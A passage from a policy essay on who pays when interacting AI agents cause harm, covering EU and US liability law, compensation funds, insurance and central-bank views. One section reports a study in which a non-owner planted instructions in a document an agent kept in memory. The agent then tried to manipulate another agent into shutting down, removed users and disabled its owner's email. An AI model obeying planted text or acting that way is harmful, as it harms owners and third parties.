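The directive covers death, injury, damage to private property and the loss of private data. Only natural persons can claim, and purely financial loss is not covered, so investors who sold at absurd prices in a flash crash and tenants who paid too much rent would get nothing. After a blackout like the Iberian one, a family might be able to claim for a refrigerator destroyed by high voltage, since the directive treats electricity as a product, but a factory could not claim for a day's lost production.

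Much of the harm that AI agents do will be financial. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) reports that JPmorgan makes customers bear the losses from its AI agent. The directive bans contract terms that limit a manufacturer's liability to injured people, but only for the damage it covers, so it does not rule out a term like JPMorgan's. Product liability may help customers even less in the United States, where courts have usually treated standalone software as a service rather than a product (Haykel, *The Stick, the Carrot, and the Net*, 2025).

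Many EU countries are also late in writing the directive into national law, which they had to do by 9 December 2026. Less than four months before the deadline, Reed Smith counted three countries that had finished (Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania), twelve with draft laws, seven at an early stage and five with no known progress. Germany has since passed its law, which takes effect on time, according to *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht* (2026). Austria closed its consultation on a draft on 12 November but had no government bill in parliament by 4 December, according to Januschewsky's *Neue Produkthaftung* (2026).

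The delay matters because a private person generally can't enforce an EU directive against a company. In a country that missed the deadline, judges must interpret existing law in line with the directive as far as they can, but they can't simply apply a presumption that national law does not contain. The victim might be able to sue the state for its delay instead.

### The case for a common fund

Anna Beckers and Gunther Teubner argue in *Three Liability Regimes for Artificial Intelligence* (2021) that the law should treat three kinds of AI risk differently. They would hold the operator of a single system responsible for its autonomous decisions, much as an employer is responsible for an employee. When a human and a machine act so closely together that nobody can separate their contributions, Beckers and Teubner would hold the network of businesses behind them liable. They propose a collective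 fund, paid for by the industry, for interconnected algorithms whose combined effects no one can trace to particular decisions.

A compensation fund suits emergent harm well because joint liability still requires the victim to find at least one liable firm, and there may be none when everyone acted lawfully. A fund also treats lawful contributors more fairly than a damages award does, because they pay a predictable charge for taking part in a risky activity without being labeled wrongdoers. But someone must decide who pays into the fund. On an exchange, the members could pay. On the open internet, it might be the companies that supply models, since there are far fewer of them than agents.

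Several industries already have such funds. After an oil spill from a tanker, the shipowner's insurer pays first, up to a limit that depends on the size of the ship. An international fund can then cover losses above the limit, and it also pays if the shipowner is exempt or insolvent. Companies that receive more than 150,000 tonnes of oil by sea in a year pay into the fund in proportion to the amount they receive, even if they had nothing to do with the ship that spilled its cargo.

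The US vaccine programme shows how a fund can simplify proof. Manufacturers pay a tax of 75 cents per dose for each disease the vaccine prevents. If an injury on an official list appears within a set time after vaccination, the programme presumes that the vaccine caused it. A fund for financial agents could use a similar list and compensate, for example, small investors whose shares sold for less than half their price ten minutes earlier. In return for easier proof, victims in the vaccine programme accept a limit of $250,000 on compensation for pain and suffering.

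Each nuclear plant operator in the United States must buy $500 million of private accident insurance per site. If an accident costs more than that, every operator owes up to about $158 million for each of its reactors, wherever the accident happened. Operators therefore pay most of the money only if it is needed.

A fund would also at least partly solve the problem of the insolvent firm. If the $100 million loss has a 10 percent chance of happening each year, the fund has to collect $10 million a year before administrative costs. A would pay $6 million, B $3 million and C $1 million, in proportion to their shares, and B's payments would already be in the fund when B failed. If the loss came in the first year, however, the fund would hold only a tenth of what it needed. To cover the rest, it would have to buy reinsurance in advance, borrow, or collect more from its members after the loss,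 as the nuclear scheme does.

The European directive lets EU countries use compensation schemes, preferably without public money, for victims when nobody can be held liable or the liable companies are insolvent. But the provision applies to people injured by defective products, so it does not cover harm from agents that were each safe on their own.

Not every mistake an agent makes requires a compensation fund, either. Haykel treats no-fault compensation as one option alongside ordinary liability and legal immunity for companies that accept outside audits. Several of his examples involve a single system with an obvious company behind it. A Canadian tribunal had no trouble ordering Air Canada to pay a passenger whom its chatbot had misinformed about a discount.

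### Why insurers are cautious

Private insurance is an alternative to a fund, but many insurers have been trying to limit their exposure to AI. The *Financial Times* reported in November 2025 that AIG, Great American and W. R. Berkley had asked US regulators for permission to use AI exclusions, although AIG said it had no plans to apply its own. Verisk, which writes standard policy terms for US insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies from January 2026. The law firm Reed Smith advises companies to check their policies' exclusions before the new European rules apply.

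Other insurers offer coverage for AI. Munich Re has insured the performance of AI systems since 2018, and the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, an American start-up, launched in 2025 to certify and insure AI agents. These insurers can test an agent before they price its coverage, but they learn little about how it will interact with other agents if they test it alone.

Insurers worry most about many claims at once. Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 firms, each with a 1 percent chance of losing $1 million in a year. It expects to pay $10 million a year. If the firms' accidents are independent, it will almost never face more than 25 claims in a year, and a modest reserve is enough. If all the firms use the same model and fail together, the expected cost is the same, but the insurer pays nothing in most years and $1 billion in one year out of 100, on average. A broker at Aon told the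 *Financial Times* that insurers could absorb a loss of several hundred million dollars at one company but not thousands of losses from one AI provider's mistake.

A compulsory fund has the same problem. It can draw on more contributors than a single insurer and collect money after the event, but a large enough failure could bankrupt the contributors too. Governments would then have to decide whether to cover the worst losses, as the US government does in part for terrorism.

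### Whether a fund makes firms careless

If a fund pays for every accident, a firm has less reason to prevent one. The oil fund, for example, charges a company the same levy per tonne whether its oil arrives in well-run ships or bad ones. Until 1993, US banks also paid the same rate for deposit insurance however risky their lending was, and many economists think this encouraged failing savings banks to gamble in the 1980s.

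The usual reply is to charge contributors according to their risk, as US deposit insurance has done since. This works only if the charge is large enough. In the earlier example, C could halve the chance of a $100 million loss by spending $2 million a year on an order limit. C contributes only $1 million to the fund, so even a complete refund would not persuade it. To get C to install the limit, the fund would have to charge it for the extra risk it creates for everyone, which is $5 million a year. A contribution based on market share, or on a firm's share of past losses, would be far too low.

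To set such a charge, the fund must estimate how much one firm's settings add to the total risk. That is easier than working out who caused a particular crash, because the fund only has to be right on average. It could start with things it can check, such as whether a program has an order limit, how quickly its owner can stop it, and how many other members use the same model. Members might also watch one another. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, US nuclear operators set up an institute to inspect and grade their plants, and their mutual property insurer has used the grades to help set premiums.

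A fund can work alongside liability for carelessness. It could pay victims promptly and then sue any member that had ignored a required safeguard. If A had switched off its order limit on the day of the $100 million loss, the fund could recover the money from A, so the other members would not have to pay for A's decision.

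## Accountability rules for populations of AI agents

A compensation fund needs a list of members to collect from. An exchange has such a list, but AI agents can deal with each other without joining any organization, and an agent's owner may not find out which other agents took part in a task until it goes wrong. Lawmakers, lawyers and AI researchers have proposed several other ways to hold someone responsible for what such agents do together.

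### How AI agents differ from trading programs

An AI agent can find other agents to work with during a task, whereas the firms in the 2010 flash crash decided in advance where their programs would trade, on exchanges with fixed rules. In a post for the *Berkeley Technology Law Journal*, Anita Srinivasan describes a common arrangement in which one agent, the *orchestrator*, takes a user's request, breaks it into subtasks and passes these to specialist agents, often from different companies. Shared protocols, such as Google's Agent2Agent, let agents from different makers exchange tasks.

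Testing cannot cover every possible combination of agents. If an orchestrator can choose any of 100 forecasting agents, and each of those can call any of 100 purchasing agents, there are 10,000 possible chains. A team that tested 50 a day would need 200 days, and by then many of the agents would have changed.

Companies will probably adopt such chains to save money. *Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) argues that the most capable models are too expensive for most tasks, so businesses will buy cheaper specialists and combine them. In its example, one agent finds a company's filings, a second extracts the figures, a third analyses the trends and an orchestrator writes the financial report. None of them could have produced the report alone. The report could also be wrong without any one agent being the sole cause, for example if the second supplied figures in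 one currency and the third assumed another.

Many agents also run on the same few models. The trading firms of 2010 mostly wrote their own programs, although those programs often reacted similarly to falling prices. Two AI agents with different owners and instructions may make the same mistake because they share a model. The company that supplies the model is then a possible defendant, though it may not have known about the deal that went wrong.

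### Agents that set each other off

Shapira and colleagues watched six agents interact on two chat servers in early 2026. Four agents ran on Kimi K2.5, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot, and two on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. The researchers did not restrict the agents' use of tools.

In one test, someone who did not own the agents told two of them, Ash and Flux, to answer each other's messages with a thought and a follow-up question. They did so for at least nine days. They also designed a protocol for coordinating agents, and Flux set up a recurring job, with no end date, to check for new messages from Ash. Each agent did what the person had asked, and neither could have kept the conversation going alone, so this is a case of emergent harm, though a very small one. The exchange used about 60,000 tokens (the word fragments by which model providers charge), which would cost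 about 60 cents at an assumed price of $10 per million.

The researchers designed this test after a false alarm. The agents' owner saw two of them replying to each other without end, panicked and shut one down. In fact, a user had been prompting them every few messages. Anyone who saw only the agents' messages would have blamed their interaction for behavior the user was prompting.

A more serious case began when a non-owner persuaded Ash to help write a "constitution" for the chat server. Ash saved a link to the document in its memory, and the non-owner could still edit it. The non-owner later added invented holidays with instructions attached. On "Agents' Security Test Day", Ash sent another agent an email meant to manipulate it into shutting down. Ash also removed people from the server because the document listed them as banned. It then shared the link with another agent without being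 asked, which exposed that agent's owner to an attacker who had never contacted the agent.

Interaction between the agents sometimes helped. When a researcher asked the two Claude agents, Doug and Mira, to move a file, Doug refused and Mira complied. They later read each other's summaries, Doug warned that the request looked like social engineering, and Mira stopped complying with such requests. In another test, both correctly rejected an email from someone posing as their owner. But both relied on the owner's chat account to confirm that the email was fake, and the email had claimed that an impostor controlled that account. Their agreement added little because both checks would have failed if the account had been compromised.

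These cases show that such failures can happen, but the study was not meant to measure how often they do. People started most of the agents' actions, and the agents' scheduled tasks often failed to run. A careful company would also grant fewer permissions than these agents had. In the constitution case, someone was attacking the system, so there is a clear wrongdoer if they can be found. The nine-day conversation is closer to harm without a culprit, but it did almost no damage.

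### No ruling on interacting agents yet

As of early December 2026, no court or regulator appears to have decided who is liable for harm that several AI agents caused by interacting. The nearest precedent is the Singapore judgment on B2C2's ether trades, where the programs were deterministic and a person had chosen every rule they followed.

Responsibility is easier to assign when only one agent is involved. In the Davos case, a man's agent agreed to a sponsorship of 24,000 Swiss francs while he slept, and there was one user, one developer and one deal to examine. Even then, people can disagree. An agent called Ash disabled its owner's email program because a non-owner had asked it to delete a secret. Shapira and colleagues list those who might be at fault: the non-owner, the owner who had not restricted access, the developers of the software that gave the agent its powers, and the provider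 of the model. They leave the question open. If Ash had passed the request to another company's agent, the list would have been nearly twice as long.

### Laws written around a single system

California's AB 316, which took effect on 1 January 2026, is the most direct attempt to stop companies from blaming their software. It bars the defence that an AI system acted autonomously, but defendants can still dispute causation and foreseeability and offer evidence that someone else was at fault.

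That last exception matters most when agents interact, because three companies can each blame the other two. AB 316 seems to remove the defence from every defendant whose AI allegedly caused the harm, although Srinivasan objects that it does not specify which of several companies loses it. The gap is in what follows, because the court still has to find a breach of duty and divide the loss after all of them have lost the defence. AB 316 places almost no burden on honest companies, and it would have changed little in the earlier cases, because hardly anyone in them argued that a program had acted on its own.

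The EU's AI Act divides its duties mainly between *providers*, who develop a system and put it on the market, and *deployers*, who use it in their work. A provider of a high-risk system must build it to keep logs, and a deployer must monitor it and tell the provider about serious incidents. The provider must report an incident to a national authority once it finds a causal link to its system, or a reasonable likelihood of one. The usual deadline is 15 days after the provider learns of the incident, but it is 10 days if someone has died and two if critical infrastructure has been seriously disrupted. EU lawmakers have moved to postpone most duties for high-risk systems until at least December 2027.

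Critics complain that these rules assume a single culprit. Srinivasan points out that when an agent calls another provider's tool while running, responsibility spreads over model providers, system providers, tool providers and deployers, none of whom can see the whole chain. The criticism is partly fair. The Act's definition of a serious incident includes harm that a system "indirectly" led to, so another system's involvement does not excuse a provider from reporting. But each provider investigates its own product. If AI systems from four providers had controlled the four power plants that disconnected one after another in the earlier example, each provider could find that its system had protected the equipment as designed. The authority might receive four reports, or none, and the providers would have no duty to investigate together.

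The reporting rules also leave out most financial harm. The Act does not class trading or shop-pricing agents as high-risk, and its list of serious incidents covers death, injury, damage to property or the environment, disruption of critical infrastructure and breaches of fundamental rights. A flash crash among AI traders would probably not count as a serious incident.

Singapore launched its Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI in January 2026. Srinivasan calls it the first government framework specifically for agentic systems. It advises organisations to limit what an agent can access before they deploy it, to name the people accountable for it, to test and monitor it, and to tell users what it can do. A deployer who followed this advice would not have given Ash free use of its tools while letting strangers give it orders. The framework is voluntary, so a victim cannot sue under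 it, although a court might treat it as evidence of what a careful deployer does.

### A chain of three companies

To show where older doctrines fail, Srinivasan imagines a chain of agents from three companies. Company X's Agent A passes a task to Company Y's Agent B, which enlists Company Z's Agent C. Harm results from their interaction, not from any single agent's output.

In a hypothetical case, a warehouse owner asks agent A to cut the electricity bill. A finds B, an energy agent, which asks C, a refrigeration agent, to switch off the freezers for the four hours when power is most expensive. B's instructions assume that a refrigeration agent will refuse if the stock is too delicate, while C's assume that whoever asks has already checked the stock. Neither agent checks, and food worth $200,000 thaws and spoils.

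The owner could first try product liability. Under the US *component parts doctrine*, liability for a badly assembled product generally falls on the assembler, not on a company that supplied a sound component. Srinivasan notes that the doctrine assumes fixed components that somebody selected in advance. Here, A chose B, and B chose C, while the task was running. A court would have to decide whether X is the assembler of a combination it never specified. It could reasonably decide that X is, since X chose to sell an agent that assembles things, but X could not have inspected the parts.

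The second doctrine is *respondeat superior*, under which an employer is liable for wrongs that employees commit in the course of their work. The employer is often liable even for acts it never authorised, or had forbidden, provided they fall within the job. Srinivasan argues that the doctrine does not apply once delegation crosses from one company to another, because no principal has then authorised the agent's specific actions, but the doctrine does not require that authorisation. The better objection is that B and C resemble independent contractors, and the law usually does not make a customer liable for a contractor's carelessness.

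That leaves a claim against X, Y and Z as joint wrongdoers. Srinivasan writes that the owner needs a record of the agents' exchanges for this, which most systems do not keep. A record would help here because it would contain B's request and C's acceptance. It would also prove causation, since the food would have survived if any of the three agents had been absent. But it would not prove that anyone was careless, because B and C each relied on a sensible-sounding assumption about the other, much as the Tupolev's crew and the designers of TCAS each relied on a different rule about whose instruction took priority.

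### Making the orchestrator's company pay

One answer is to pick a responsible company in advance. Srinivasan suggests that legislators choose between joint and several liability, liability divided according to fault, and a rebuttable presumption that the developer of the orchestrating agent bears primary responsibility. Under the presumption, the warehouse owner would sue X, and X would have to prove that Y or Z was to blame. The presumption also avoids Tibebu and Shemtaga's impossibility theorem, because X's share no longer depends on what X could foresee.

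Under Burgess's Downstream Principle, agent C's owner would pay instead, because C was the last agent free to refuse. Holding X liable encourages it to choose partners more carefully, while holding C's owner liable encourages the owner to make C check the stock. C's check seems cheaper in this case, but the warehouse owner has never heard of C and may struggle to find out who runs it. If X were presumed liable but had a right to recover from Z, the warehouse owner could first bring a claim against a company it knows.

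MakerDAO's borrowers would have gained the most from a presumption against whoever developed the coordinating program. The lending system's own program ran the auctions and relied on strangers' programs to bid. The borrowers would have had a defendant, the Maker Foundation, which would have had to explain why it was acceptable to sell their ether for nothing. The presumption would not have applied to the booksellers or the traders in the flash crash, because no program coordinated them.

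The drawback of this rule is that it discourages companies from working with newcomers. Suppose X's agent makes a million handoffs a year, and ten of them cause losses averaging $200,000 each. X would then pay $2 million a year, or $2 per handoff. If X could halve the losses by spending 50 cents per handoff to vet its partners, it would save $1 for every 50 cents spent, which is the incentive the rule is meant to create. But X would probably restrict its agent to a short list of established companies, and a newcomer with a better agent might never get onto it.

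### Reading fault from how an agent works

Even when a victim has found the right company, some claims require proof of what somebody intended or foresaw. In *Operational Agency*, Mukherjee and Chang (2026) propose inferring this from the AI system's observable characteristics, without making the system a legal person. Its goal-directedness would be a proxy for intent, its predictive processing for foresight, and its safety architecture for the standard of care. Their operational agency graph maps how people, companies and AI systems influenced one another, so that a court can trace fault to developers, deployers and users.

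Mukherjee and Chang's main example concerns copyright. A user asks an agent called CreatorBot for a report on market trends. CreatorBot designs several ScraperBots, which copy large amounts of copyrighted material. Nobody can sue the bots. The user gave a general and lawful instruction, did not know about the copying and could not supervise it. The developer can argue that CreatorBot is a general-purpose tool with many lawful uses. Mukherjee and Chang conclude that the agent's autonomy shields every human involved from liability.

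With their method, a court could ask whether the developer had rewarded CreatorBot for gathering as much material as possible, whether the system could recognise protected works, and whether it had any check against copying them. If it could recognise them and had no check, the developer looks careless even though no employee knew about this job. Responsibility is easier to assign here than in Srinivasan's chain because every bot was created because of one user's request to one company's product.

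The method could also cover misconduct that nobody planned, which Sarao's case did not test. Sarao planned his cancellations and later admitted it. An AI trader told only to earn profits might learn to place and cancel misleading orders without anyone having planned it. Prosecutors would then find no guilty plan, but a civil court could infer the owner's fault from what the training rewarded and which safeguards were missing.

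It would have worked less well for B2C2's ether trades. The firm's program looks innocent by the proxy for foresight, because it made no prediction about why anyone would pay 250 times the market price, but bad by the proxy for care, because it didn't compare its fallback price with anything. A judge would have to decide which proxy mattered more. If foresight did, companies could protect themselves by building cruder agents. The Singapore majority created a similar incentive for programmers to avoid thinking about mistakes.

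The method is also expensive, since both sides would need experts and the claimant would need access to the agent's instructions, training and model. It can establish fault only where a person made a poor choice. In the warehouse example, an expert might find that A, B and C each had adequate safeguards by the standards of their own trades.

### Treating a group of agents as a firm

Courts can already hold a company liable for a decision that no single employee made, without sorting out each employee's part in it. Tomašev and colleagues suggest that groups of AI agents may come to resemble companies, acting as coherent units and pursuing goals that their individual members do not have. If so, a court might treat such a group as one defendant and take compensation from its members' shared assets.

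Courts have begun to do something similar with organisations that exist mainly as programs. In 2024 a federal judge in California allowed a claim to proceed against large investors in Lido DAO, a blockchain organisation with no company behind it, on the theory that they were general partners. Partners are liable for the partnership's debts. Applied to MakerDAO, that reasoning would have made at least the larger MKR holders liable for the failed auctions, and they could not have escaped liability by voting against compensation. But an investor who had opposed the auction rules might have owed far more than the investment was worth.

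Deciding which agents belong to the group is harder. Tomašev and colleagues propose ways to detect when a network of agents has become generally intelligent, including a search for stable clusters that exchange a great deal of information. Such clusters are poor evidence of a firm, because agents can interact densely without a common purpose. During the flash crash, fast traders passed thousands of contracts among themselves within seconds. On a map of the market they would have looked like one tightly connected organisation, although they were competitors, each trying to sell before the others. A sensible test would also require shared assets, a common decision procedure or an agreed division of profits, and most chance encounters between agents have none of these.

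Tomašev and colleagues concentrate on prevention. They want agents to trade in insulated markets with four layers of defence: market design, the safety of each agent, monitoring, and regulation. Agents would reach outside data through vetted gateways, and a person would verify their outputs before they affected the real world. Human verification would have stopped the $23 million book at the first absurd price and Knight Capital's trading long before it reached four million trades. But it would also remove much of the reason for using agents, because transactions could go no faster than people could approve them.

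### Logs and common rules

Srinivasan also wants regulators to require a log at every handoff as evidence of which agent acted, what instructions it received, what it produced and which developer built it. A verifiable identity standard would connect each agent to its developer. Srinivasan wants both in place before serious harm forces courts to improvise.

Mandatory logs would have shortened regulators' months-long investigation of the flash crash. If they included human messages, they would also have revealed the person behind the apparent loop between Shapira and colleagues' agents. The proposed fields omit the model version and the information an agent had when it acted, both of which an investigator needs. The Consolidated Audit Trail for share trading has been expensive and has led to years of argument over privacy. Agents' messages are longer and more personal than share orders, so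 storing them centrally would be harder to justify than requiring each company to keep its own.

A log proves what happened without preventing it. In their report for the Australian government, Reid and colleagues start by asking who is able to act, and the answer differs across the report's three tiers. A single organisation can change any of its agents. When several organisations share a system under agreed rules, none can change the others' agents, and failures can come from the organisations' differing incentives. On the open internet, failures can appear across whole populations of agents, and the remedies depend on public infrastructure and collective action.

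The middle tier covers most of the earlier disasters. Airlines, controllers and equipment makers shared the airspace over Überlingen under contradictory rules. The power plants shared a grid, but nobody had simulated their settings together. A common rulebook, with one body responsible for its consistency, could have removed the contradictions over Überlingen and would have helped with the grid. In the warehouse, the food would have been saved by an agreed rule that the refrigeration agent always checks the stock. Pilots now have a similar rule, which is to follow TCAS even when a controller contradicts it.

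Common rules take time to negotiate, bind only members, and require those members to give up some control over their own agents. Reid and colleagues make no policy recommendations, and they do not cover dealings between consumers' own agents or cases in which a person breaks the agreed rules. A legislator can therefore use their classification to see that nobody is in a position to prevent a certain failure, but not to decide who should pay for it.

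### Agents with assets of their own

If an agent's owner is bankrupt, dead or impossible to find, a victim may want to claim against the agent itself. Full legal personhood would allow that, but the victim could recover little unless the agent owned something, and owners could use personhood to shift their own liability to an agent with few assets. Mukherjee and Chang reject personhood and note that Idaho and Utah have ruled it out by statute.

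A fund tied to the agent would achieve much of the same result without personhood. Mukherjee and Chang describe a Roman precedent. Enslaved people had no legal personality, but a master could give one a fund, the *peculium*, to do business with. If the master had ordered a transaction, he owed the full amount. If it arose from managing the fund, creditors could recover only up to the fund's value.

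Suppose the man in the Davos case had given his agent a fund of 5,000 francs. He had asked for a speaking slot or meetings and had not ordered the sponsorship, so under the Roman rule the organiser could collect only 5,000 of the promised 24,000 francs, leaving it 19,000 short. That seems tolerable if the organiser could look up the size of the fund before agreeing, as a lender checks a company's assets. The limit is much less fair to someone who never chose to deal with the agent, such as an investor who loses money in a crash.

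For those victims, a regulator could require a bond, which is money an owner deposits before its agent may operate. Leibo and colleagues' proposal to seize an agent's operating funds, as a court arrests a ship, works only if there is money left to seize, and a bond would guarantee some. In the earlier example of a $100 million loss, the insolvent firm B owed $30 million, and a $5 million bond would have covered a sixth of that. To cover it all, B would have had to set aside $30 million, which at 5 percent interest costs $1.5 million a year whether or not anything goes wrong. Many start-ups could not afford this, though large companies could. Crypto exchanges already take deposits from every trader, but on 10 October 2025 the deposits still fell short for some positions.

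### The Bank of England on AI traders

Financial supervisors are more interested in preventing a crash than in deciding who pays for it. In *Agents of change*, a speech on 30 June, Bank of England deputy governor Sarah Breeden said trading firms still used autonomous AI mostly for lower-risk work such as research, but that this could change quickly (Breeden, 2026). She said agents that respond alike to the same triggers could make markets more volatile in times of stress, especially if their objectives drift from the original ones. She therefore saw the question broadening from whether firms can use models well to whether the financial system can observe and contain what the models do.

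The Bank is working with Germany's central bank and the Bank for International Settlements on simulations to find out which features of an agent's design lead to herding. Breeden raised two possible remedies for further study. One is a market-wide circuit breaker or kill switch in case faulty AI models cause a meltdown. The other is to build public policy objectives into agents' goals.

Both address a failure that inspections of individual firms missed in the sterling crash, when dealers withdrew together for reasons that made sense for each of them. With a kill switch, it would be difficult to choose whose trading to stop. If it stopped only AI agents, it would remove their offers to buy along with their sales, and prices might fall further. If it stopped everyone, it would have to work across all the linked markets, or it could repeat the problem of August 2015, when pauses in trading individual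 shares left traders unable to value the funds that held them.

Public objectives would cost the firms that adopt them money. Suppose an agent is trying to sell 10,000 shares at $100, but a rule makes it wait because too many others are selling. If the price drops to $97 before it can sell, its owner loses $30,000 for the benefit of the market, while a competitor without the rule sells at $100. Few firms would accept that voluntarily, so a regulator would have to impose the rule on all of them and decide how much loss it could fairly demand.

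On payments, the speech was about liability. If someone tells an agent to refill the fridge, payment companies and regulators need to settle how the person gives consent, how to resolve disputes, and who pays for a mistaken or fraudulent purchase. Breeden offered no answer, but said that "our frameworks were not built to contemplate autonomous agents" and that human approval of every action was unlikely to be realistic. Her doubt about human approval puts the Bank at odds with Tomašev and colleagues, who propose human checks. Seers, in *Bank of England's Breeden signals new rules to govern agentic AI*, read the speech as a possible change of course after years of the Bank insisting that existing rules were enough.

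In *Monsters in the deep?* (Hall, 2024), Jonathan Hall, an external member of the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, explored two ways AI models could threaten financial stability. In November 2026 he warned that autonomous trading agents could collude, amplify volatility and threaten the supply of willing buyers and sellers (Jakubowski, 2026, *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress*). A supervisor needs different evidence to detect collusion than to detect a sudden withdrawal of buyers and sellers. Detecting collusion requires looking at how agents respond to each other over months of calm trading, whereas a withdrawal may last less than a minute.

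The committee's own assessment that month covered payments and investment services as well as trading. It examined what might happen when many agents respond to similar information or interact across institutions, according to Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026). The committee does not appear to think the danger has arrived. The Bank of England's *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services*, a 2026 letter to Parliament, indicated that firms' use of such AI did not yet threaten the whole system, but that the risks could grow rapidly. The committee has asked the Bank and the FCA for further work on agents in payments and financial markets. The Bank and the FCA therefore have a chance, which regulators of the earlier programs did not have in May 2010, to set rules on logs, limits and liability before AI agents handle much of the trading.
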